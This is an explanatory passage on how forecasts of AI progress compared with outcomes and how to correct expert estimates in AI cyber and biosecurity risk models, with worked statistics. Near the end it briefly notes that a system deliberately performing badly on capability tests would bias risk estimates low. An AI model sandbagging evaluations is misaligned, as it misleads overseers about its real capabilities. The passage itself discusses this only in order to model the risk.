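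Part of the problem may come from mixing fields. If errors are lognormal in every field but the dispersion is 0.3 in some and 1.5 in others, the pooled errors will have fatter tails than any single lognormal with the same variance. Estimating a separate dispersion for each field, with partial pooling, would then remove some of the excess weight in the tails.

A single extreme error can distort a lognormal correction. Suppose 20 log errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the next estimate is 3,000 times too low, a log error of −8. The average falls to −0.38, so the analyst would multiply every future estimate by about 1.5. The standard deviation rises to nearly 2, which increases the error factor from 4.4 to about 24. The correction then shifts ordinary estimates unnecessarily and makes their intervals far too wide, while another error of the same size would still fall well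 outside the interval.

An outlier would hardly move the median of the 21 log errors, so the median is a useful check on the estimated bias. The analyst can also reduce an outlier's influence by using a Student-t likelihood for each case. The earlier model for short records already produces Student-t errors.

A single extreme error can also determine which method scores better. With normal errors and a dispersion of 0.9, a miss of 8 on the log scale lowers that case's log score by about 40 compared with a perfect estimate. Under the Student-t distribution from the earlier five-outcome example, the drop is about 11. In a test of 100 cases, a drop of 40 in one case lowers the average score by 0.4, which could reverse the ranking of two methods. The analyst should keep a genuine outlier in the test, but also report the median absolute log error and the log score comparison without that case.

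## How forecasts of AI progress have compared with outcomes

Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI systems would score on tests, and one large group expected AI companies to make only half the revenue they did in 2025. But forecasters overestimated how much language models would help novices in a laboratory. An analyst correcting a forecast about AI therefore has to know who made it and what kind of question it was about. The record is short, since nearly all the settled forecasts date from 2021 or later.

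### The settled forecasts

Many of the forecasts come from an online survey about AI progress in 2025, which 421 people answered around the start of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes. Most respondents followed the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The oldest forecast comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley organized in 2021. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the contest's prediction for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

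Two studies concern biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about what language models would soon be able to do. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 people to predict the result of a laboratory trial. The remaining forecasts come from an expert panel and from AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

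The table gives the error as the log-odds of the forecast minus the log-odds of the outcome for percentages, and as ln E for other quantities. It expresses the virology wait as a rate, so a negative error in any row about AI systems means the systems did better, or arrived sooner, than the forecasters expected.

| Quantity | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
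| MATH score, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | 12.7% | about 50% | −1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | early 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 2025 survey | early 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 2025 survey | early 2025 | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2025 survey | early 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |
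| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 2025 survey | early 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 2025 survey | early 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.64 |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2025 survey | early 2025 | 2% | 0.625% | +1.18 |
| Years until AI matches a top team of virologists | biology experts and generalists | months before April 2025 | more than 5 | under 0.5 | below −2.3 |
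| Pace of AI progress in 2025 | AI 2027 | April 2025 | 100% | 65%, later 75% | +0.43, later +0.29 |
| Novices who complete three lab tasks with AI | 77 forecasters | 2025 | 27% | 5.2% | +1.91 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | expert panel | before February 2026 | 14% | about 33%, on different problems | about −1.1 |

The 12 errors average about −0.3, a figure that describes almost none of them.

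Log-odds are a reasonable scale for test scores, though the evidence is thin. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and on its harder successor. In log-odds, the slope of the line relating them was 0.98, so the harder test lowered all the scores by about the same amount. In raw percentages, the slope was 1.31. With only six systems, the data are consistent with log-odds slopes from 0.79 to 1.16.

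### Underestimates of test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have outcomes. Four of those 38 were about what AI systems could do, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

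| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are the probabilities of a result at least that good, and the forecasts were roughly normally distributed, the outcomes averaged 1.4 standard deviations above the superforecasters' medians and 0.75 above the experts'. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would underestimate the outcomes by as much as the superforecasters did about once in 400 tries. But better language models helped with all four, so the results were correlated. At an assumed correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the chance of a calibrated group underestimating by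 as much rises to about 1 in 26 for the superforecasters' error and 1 in 6 for the experts'.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The log errors, +3.5 and +4.1, are larger than any in the AI table. Superforecasters are evidently not pessimistic about technology in general, and a correction learned from their AI forecasts would have made their carbon capture forecast less accurate.

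Across all settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Tests of corrections for AI forecasts should include that algorithm for comparison.

Experts in the institute's later panel still underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored about 33%, years earlier than the experts had expected. The benchmark's organizers keep adding new problems, so the forecast and the score refer to slightly different tests, and the error of −1.1 in log-odds is approximate.

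### Opposite errors in virology

Forecasts about biology show that a bias can change sign quickly within one field. The Virology Capabilities Test measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Most people Williams and colleagues surveyed had expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, in the months after the survey.

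The experts forecast a wait of at least five years, and the actual wait was at most six months, so they overestimated it by a factor of at least ten. Part of that error may have come from misjudging what existing models could do. If the newest models could already have passed the test when the experts answered, but nobody had yet given it to them, the true wait was zero. The error would then be little evidence of how well the experts predict the speed of progress.

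The trial measured what people could do with such models. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use language models as well as the internet. In that group, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The table shows each group's median forecasts and their log-odds errors.

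| Forecasters | Internet only | Error | With language models | Error | Overestimate of the models' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | +0.23 | 16.2% | +1.26 | 1.03 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | +0.66 | 27% | +1.91 | 1.25 |
| Virologists | 30% | +1.80 | 40% | +2.50 | 0.70 |

The last column subtracts the first error from the second. The virologists made the largest errors overall, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do, both with and without AI. But they overestimated the models' benefit less than the superforecasters did.

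The percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.7 in log-odds, so the overestimate of 1.25 is a little less than two standard errors from zero. The forecasts were clearly too high for the group with AI, but it is less certain that the forecasters overestimated the benefit of having AI.

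Superforecasters and biosecurity specialists took part in both studies. An analyst who estimated their bias from the virology test and used it to correct their forecast for the trial would have raised a forecast that was already too high. High scores on a written test do not guarantee that a novice can do the same work in a laboratory.

### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

Respondents to the 2025 survey also forecast AI revenue, and their median forecast was about half the outcome. Epoch AI suggests that one cause was an outdated starting figure. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total was about $6.4 billion by December.

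The effect of the survey's outdated revenue figure depends on how respondents reasoned. The forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times that figure. If respondents expected revenue to grow that much in one year, they would have forecast $21.8 billion had they known the December total, and their log error would have been −0.33 instead of −0.64. If they knew the figure was four months old, they expected revenue to grow by a factor of about 2.5 in a year, and would still have forecast $16 billion from the December total. The old figure therefore explains at most half of the error. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8 in the year.

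The respondents also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, there was a 12% chance of this happening, so it is only weak evidence that the probabilities were too low. A fourth forecast, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

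Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. However, all the intervals were for just seven outcomes.

### Forecasters who expected faster progress

AI 2027 erred in the other direction, overestimating the pace of technical progress. The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, then revised this to about 75%. A development that the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 16 months at 75%. The revision reduced the log error by about a third, and the project was grading its own forecasts.

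For the same year, the AI 2027 team expected faster progress than occurred, while the survey's respondents were close on most benchmarks and too low on one. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a new survey that will add another year of outcomes.

Survey respondents who thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Epoch AI found them slightly less accurate than the rest, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39), so the result does not show that people with short timelines always expect too much.

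The forecasters' one clear overestimate as a group, on SWE-bench Verified, may be partly due to the test itself. Together, the models that Epoch AI had run had solved 87% of the problems at least once. To score 88%, a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

### Whether the bias has shrunk since 2022

Forecast errors on benchmarks look smaller now than they used to. Steinhardt's forecasters had an error of −1.9 on the MATH score. Forecasts of the four percentage scores in the 2025 survey had an average error of −0.27, with a standard error of 0.34, so they show no clear bias.

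The forecasters also differed from year to year. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament drew on general forecasters and domain experts, while the 2025 survey attracted people who followed AI closely and mostly expected rapid progress. The panel that underestimated LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 was more like the 2022 participants, and its error of about −1.1 does not suggest that experts in general have stopped underestimating progress. Giving older errors less weight would not correct for this, because it would treat a change of forecasters as a change in bias.

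OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model during the survey also affected the forecasts. The model's reported score on FrontierMath was 24%, compared with a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI notes that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect, but it combines these low and high forecasts.

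To tell whether a group has learned, an analyst needs several years of its forecasts on the same kind of question, made equally far in advance. The annual survey and the expert panel could eventually provide them.

### Changing tests and missing outcomes

Benchmarks change between the forecast and the outcome. OSWorld's developers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first gave the year's best score as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. This single correction changed the log error from −0.27 to −0.57, more than doubling the apparent bias.

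A new version of a measure can also stretch its scale. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of this measure and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If a forecaster correctly predicted three doublings on the old version, the new version would show 3.6, and the forecast would appear to have a log error of −0.43.

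Contamination, in which test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, also raises scores. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time. A forecaster who judged the models' real knowledge correctly would still have predicted too low a score. That error belongs in the term h, the gap between what the forecaster meant and what the data measure. An analyst who puts it into b will overestimate future abilities.

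Early resolution biases the record in the same direction, because forecasts that underestimate progress resolve first. Williams and colleagues asked about 13 scenarios for language models. AI has clearly met the condition for the virology test and probably the one for long-form questions about biological threats. Most experts expected these abilities between 2030 and 2040, so if progress on the rest is slower than they think, nobody will know for a decade. Unresolved questions should stay in the record as censored cases.

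Even the settled evidence comes from few sources. Of the 71 measurements of AI progress that Costa collected, 52 (73%) came from a single METR program. By a standard index, the collection is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 measurements share the resulting error.

Costa also found that only 7 of the 62 systems had both a METR measurement and a public estimate of the computing power used to train them, mainly because companies that keep their models private rarely publish how much they used. A forecast that extrapolates ability from computing power therefore depends on very little matched data. Costa chose the 62 systems for the audit and did not try to cover every release, so the exact percentages may not hold for other sets of systems.

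### From short-range forecasts to general AI

There is no settled forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They argue that a good record on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to forecasts of AGI.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A single correction factor for waiting times, learned from benchmarks, would be right for both dates only if researchers make the same proportional error on each.

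In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and the risks they assigned to the period up to 2100. Short-range accuracy therefore gives an analyst little reason to favor the more worried forecasters or the less worried ones. Accurate short-range forecasters may still do better on long-range questions, and the tournament's next group of outcomes, in 2030, will allow a first check. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

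Sarma and colleagues also see no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more. On the narrower questions resolved so far, domain experts did better on AI test scores in 2022, while superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial. This supports the RAND argument, because a bias that can reverse between a virology test and a virology laboratory can easily change between test scores and AGI. An analyst can still learn something from the old errors, but the uncertainty about how well they transfer to other questions has to be large.

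Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which chip makers came to use as a planning target. If AI companies treat a published forecast this way, it may come true without showing much about the forecaster's judgment.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts, and an analyst can correct them much as they would correct a human expert's. The models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) say in *AIA Forecaster* that a model will often give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%, and they think training on human feedback is the likely cause.

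Alur and colleagues built a system at the investment firm Bridgewater that runs several copies of a model, each searching the news independently. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the copies and searches for facts that would settle them. The last step, Platt scaling, adjusts the log-odds of the forecast linearly, with a shift α and a slope β. Alur and colleagues show that this generalizes extremizing, which moves probabilities away from 50%.

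The slope β should be applied carefully to low probabilities because it can shrink them greatly. With α at zero, turning 60% into 85% takes a β of 4.3, which would also turn a stated 5% into about 3 in a million. A β of 1.5 turns 5% into 1.2% and 1% into 0.1%, and few records could be used to check figures that small.

Separate runs of the same model can produce quite different forecasts, and Alur and colleagues found a simple average of them hard to improve on. When they had a model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. As with human panels, though, averaging does not remove errors that all the runs share.

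On ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions, the Bridgewater system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, it was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than the price alone. These results come from the system's developers, Alur and colleagues. Tests on past events can overstate a model's accuracy if the outcome appeared in its training data or search results, so they built a tool to detect such leaks and ran a smaller test on live markets.

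Other evaluations found language models slightly less accurate than the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. With models improving by about 0.016 a year, it projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes the bots on the forecasting site Metaculus as better than the public and worse than the best forecasters.

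Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claims of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new models with an aging set of human forecasts, and points out that Metaculus's professionals have won every quarterly contest against bots. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, also from the company, adds that only a fraction of the questions have settled, most of them short-range. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but the shortage of settled long-range questions does limit what anyone can learn about ten-year forecasts. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives 2028 as superforecasters' median forecast for when AI will beat their score.

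A language model can build a long forecasting record faster than a human expert can. A set of 1,610 questions about independent events, each with a probability of about 20%, would determine α with a standard error of about 0.06. Few human experts will ever have that many settled forecasts. However, the record belongs to one version of one model, and a new version may give more or less extreme probabilities. The analyst should treat each release as a possible change point and test the new version on recently settled questions, making sure it cannot look up the answers.

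## Correcting the estimates in an AI risk model

Published risk models for AI resemble a reactor's event tree, except that experts supply many more of the numbers, and very few of those numbers can be checked against outcomes. The analyst can use the record of past AI forecasts to correct some of the estimates, mainly those about what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date. For most of the others, the analyst can only widen the uncertainty range, which can change the model's result as much as the corrections do.

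### Who supplied the numbers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading proposals. One, from the research organization SaferAI, estimates the harm from specific attack scenarios. The other uses Bayesian networks, which link events through conditional probabilities, to set limits on acceptable risk. The paper lists several obstacles to using these networks, including the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts.

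SaferAI began with a pilot on a single node. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. The experts received a baseline of 25% for a group without AI. They then saw five tasks from the Cybench benchmark, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5½ hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its language model could solve.

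Seven experts answered every question, and the organizers excluded two participants who had misread the question. The experts estimated the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range multiplies the odds of success by between 2 and 5.6. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the benchmark meant. One group thought a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that solving contest puzzles is weak evidence of being able to build real malware, which involves many connected problems.

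*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps, each conditional on the one before. The full project covers nine scenarios, from phishing to espionage.

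Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part in two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. The risk model has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a lowest and highest plausible value and a stated confidence. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates while playing five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

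The ransomware model has estimates from both human experts and a language model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the same pattern holds for the other eight risk models, they give lower risks than they would with human experts' estimates, though nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

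### Which nodes anyone has checked

SaferAI has not yet compared its estimates of AI's effect with real attacks, and Murray and colleagues say that no objective data link benchmark scores to attackers' success. The best Cybench score had reached 82% by the end of 2025, so real models have come close to the most advanced case the pilot asked about. But checking the answer for that case would require knowing how often criminal groups with such a model succeed.

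*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports another test of SaferAI's process. The modelers falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is good evidence that he read the figures carefully, but weaker evidence that the other nine were right, because he and the modelers could share a mistake.

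One node in biology has been checked. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities. One of those was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which AI did years before most respondents expected. The 1.5% estimate will be much harder to check, because five years without such an epidemic would favor an annual risk of 0.3% over 1.5% by only 1.06 to 1.

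### Sorting the nodes

The analyst should first sort the nodes by the outcomes available for similar questions.

| Kind of node | Example | Comparable outcomes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability by a date | AI reaches a given test score | about a dozen settled forecasts | shift and widen |
| Effect of AI on people's success | novices complete laboratory tasks | one trial | widen, with little or no shift |
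| Frequency of common attacks | attackers exploit a company's software | the company's own logs | update on the counts |
| Rare or unprecedented harm | a human-caused epidemic | almost none | widen only |

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), an example of the third kind, estimates the daily risk that attackers will exploit a weakness in an organization's software. The parameters start as expert estimates and move toward the organization's own observations as these accumulate.

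Next, the analyst chooses the part of the record that matches the node's question type, forecasters and time horizon. Suppose a domain expert gives AI a 20% chance of reaching some capability by a certain date. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament are a better match than the 2025 survey's respondents, who followed AI closely. On four AI questions, outcomes averaged 0.75 standard deviations above those experts' medians. Shifting the expert's whole distribution up by that much would raise the 20% to 46%, multiplying the odds by about 3.5. But the four questions are correlated and provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. With a standard normal prior for the shift, the estimate becomes 35%, a little more than twice the original odds.

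The analyst also has to know what kind of figure the expert gave. SaferAI treats an expert's best guess as the mode, the most likely value, which is lower than the median for a skewed quantity such as the number of attackers. For a lognormal with a σ of 0.9, the mode is 0.44 times the median. Treating modes as medians when comparing them with outcomes would make an unbiased expert appear to have a bias of −0.81.

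After correcting the nodes that have a matching record, the analyst adds transfer uncertainty, runs the model with the new distributions, and stores both the original and the corrected forecasts to score later.

These steps don't add any paths that the model omits. Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term for unlisted causes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. The total can therefore be too low even if the estimate at every node is right, as with the reactor studies.

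### A three-node example

Murray and colleagues quote a simple formula for a harmful scenario from earlier work by Wisakanto and colleagues. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. As an invented example, suppose an expert gives these estimates:

- AI gains the capability by a certain date: 0.2
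- somebody attempts an attack, given the capability: 0.1
- the attack succeeds, given an attempt: 0.05

The product is 0.001. Suppose the record supports tripling the odds of the first node, which is toward the upper end of what the tournament suggests. The node's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, so its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.43 and the product rises to 0.0021.

The analyst has no matching record for the other two nodes, so he widens their distributions without shifting the medians. With a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the 90% interval runs from 2.1% to 37% for an attempt and from 1.0% to 21% for success. The means still rise, to 13.4% and 7.3%, because an estimate of a small probability can be too low by more than it can be too high. If the errors at the two nodes are independent, the expected product becomes 0.0042. Widening the distributions doubles the expected product, nearly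 as large an effect as correcting the first node.

The analyst should accept this increase if he believes the expert's log-odds are equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount. In that case, about 7.3% of the events to which the expert gives 5% will happen. If the analyst believes the expert is calibrated, so that 5% of these events will happen, he should spread the possible probabilities around a mean of 5%, which keeps the expected product at 0.0021. The expert's figures can't show which belief is true without outcomes, so the analyst should say whether he held the medians or the means fixed. The calculations below hold the medians fixed before any shift.

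### A shared bias along the chain

As in the reactor's event tree, errors in the same direction multiply along a chain. If the estimates at five nodes are each too low by a factor of 1.5, their product is too low by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6. With ten such nodes, the factor is 58.

Bias distorts the estimate less when steps are likely, since a probability of 85% cannot be too low by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a probability of 5% to 7.3%, 50% to 60%, and 85% to only 89%. The risk of a large error is therefore greatest in chains of unlikely events and in factors with no upper limit, such as attempts per year.

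In the three-node example, if one unknown bias affects both the attempt and success estimates, the expected product is 0.0076 instead of 0.0042, because attempts are more likely in the same runs in which they succeed more often.

SaferAI's method allows for part of this. Each run of the simulation takes all its factors from one randomly chosen expert, so an expert who gives consistently high figures also gets a high total. A single expert can therefore strongly influence the mean. If eight of nine experts agreed and the ninth gave figures three times as high for each of five factors, the ninth expert's total would be 243 times theirs and the mean would be 28 times theirs. In the ransomware study, the mean of the human experts' total risk lay above the middle half of the distribution, so relatively few high values contributed much of it.

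If all nine experts share a bias, drawing one expert at a time cannot reveal it. To model a shared bias, the analyst can draw one random shift per run, apply it to every node of the same kind, and then add a separate error for each node.

Weak testing of AI systems could create such a bias. Murray and colleagues note that their models assume accurate capability evaluations. If testers don't try hard enough to bring out what a system can do, or the system deliberately performs badly, every estimate that depends on its score will tend to be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter once the models include it.

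### Whether a timing bias carries over to harm

Experts who expect AI capabilities to arrive later than they do may also underestimate attacks and damage. Both errors could come from expecting the near future to resemble the present, which leads people to underestimate how quickly tools improve and how quickly criminals adopt them. The pilot's experts also started from a baseline without AI, which may have kept their later estimates too close to it. Some participants, however, felt an opposite pressure to raise their estimate with each task, because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty.

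The best evidence against carrying the bias over is the laboratory trial, where forecasters expected too much of AI instead of too little. The bias also need not carry over logically, because the second and third nodes are about what happens once the capability exists, and an expert who is wrong about when it arrives can still be right about those nodes.

Timing can affect a conditional node if the question has a deadline. Suppose the expert expects the capability, if it arrives at all, to arrive six months before the deadline, and gives a 10% chance of an attempt in those six months. If the capability arrives two years earlier than expected, attackers have two and a half years. At the same rate, the chance of at least one attempt is 41%. To separate the effect of the arrival date from the rate of attempts, the analyst should ask for a yearly rate of attempts after the capability arrives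 and calculate the available time from the corrected arrival date.

### How the answer depends on the transfer variance

The analyst can also carry over part of the bias. Let a be the shift in log-odds for capability nodes, here ln 3, or 1.1, and treat it as known. Suppose the shift for each kind of question has two parts, one common to all kinds, with variance 1 − T², and one specific to that kind, with variance T². Before the analyst sees any record, the shift for harm nodes has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Once a is known, it has

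mean = (1 − T²)a

variance = 1 − (1 − T²)²

This variance is the transfer uncertainty. The table keeps the first node at 0.43 and applies the same uncertain shift to the other two.

| T² | Factor applied to the odds of both harm nodes | Standard deviation of the shift | Median product | 90% interval | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.015 | none | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.66 | 0.0093 | 0.0013 to 0.048 | 0.015 |
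| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.87 | 0.0058 | 0.0004 to 0.052 | 0.013 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.97 | 0.0035 | 0.0002 to 0.046 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 to 0.034 | 0.0076 |

Going from full transfer to none lowers the product's median by a factor of seven but only halves its mean. As the analyst carries over less of the shift, he becomes less certain about the harm nodes, and the added uncertainty keeps the mean high. The dispute about transfer therefore matters much more to an analyst who reports the median than to one who reports the mean.

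The mean depends heavily on the total variance, though. If the analyst thought the shift for harm nodes had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the expected product in the last row would be 0.0032. An analyst should publish a table like this one instead of a single corrected number, because the record is not yet enough to determine either variance.

A single relevant outcome can change the correction substantially. With T² at 0.5, the analyst would multiply the odds of success by 1.7. In the laboratory trial, however, the forecasters overestimated the models' benefit by 1.25 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.7. If such errors also vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.9, combining this result with the transferred shift gives a multiplier of 0.9, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. Novices in a laboratory are only a rough guide to cybercriminals, but the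 calculation is a reason to leave harm nodes unshifted for now and keep their intervals wide.

### What modelers should log now

Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing the predictions of influential models with outcomes as evidence accumulates. This will be possible only if the modelers keep sufficiently detailed records of what each expert meant and knew.

| What to log | Why the analyst will need it |
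|---|---|
| The exact question, its conditions and deadline, and the source that will settle it | To tell an expert's error from a difference in definitions |
| Whether the figure is a mode, median or mean, with its interval and stated confidence | To calculate bias and calibration correctly |
| Every round's estimate, with the expert's reasons and a code for the expert | To follow individuals without publishing their names |
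| The baseline, scores and past errors the expert had seen | To avoid correcting someone who has already adjusted |
| The benchmark's version, test procedure, computing budget, scoring method and date | To compare results after the benchmark changes |
| For estimates by a language model, its version, prompt and assigned role | To treat a new version as a new forecaster |

The pilot shows why the wording matters. Its experts asked how well the target was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a task once or every time. Murray and colleagues published the individual estimates and reasons, so a later analyst can see changes that the average alone would have hidden, such as one expert's move from 75% to 30% on the easiest task after the discussion.

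Some AI companies define their risk thresholds precisely enough to score forecasts against them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that xAI counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Magic, another AI developer, set its cyber threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. Scoring forecasts against that threshold would first require an agreed way to measure attackers' costs.

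When a benchmark changes, its developers should run the old and new versions on the same systems. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, far more than the six or seven in his comparisons.

Many conditional nodes will never have an observed outcome. Even after the correction, the chance that anyone attempts the attack in the three-node example is about 4%, so the estimate of success will probably remain unscored. Modelers therefore need to record forecasts of more common events that depend on the same judgments. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks.

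They also mention a prediction that security companies could check against attack data. Under one of their models, each criminal group would carry out many more "double extortion" attacks, in which it both encrypts and steals data, once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws. The outcome could be hard to interpret because AI and attackers' methods are changing at the same time. The ransomware group Clop, for example, increasingly steals data without encrypting it. If others do the same, the count of double extortion attacks could fall even while AI makes the groups more effective, so the log should also include total ransomware attacks.

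Forecasters can also record in advance how they would respond to evidence. For the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 participants how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk. These answers let an analyst revise a harm estimate when the trial ends, without waiting for an epidemic.
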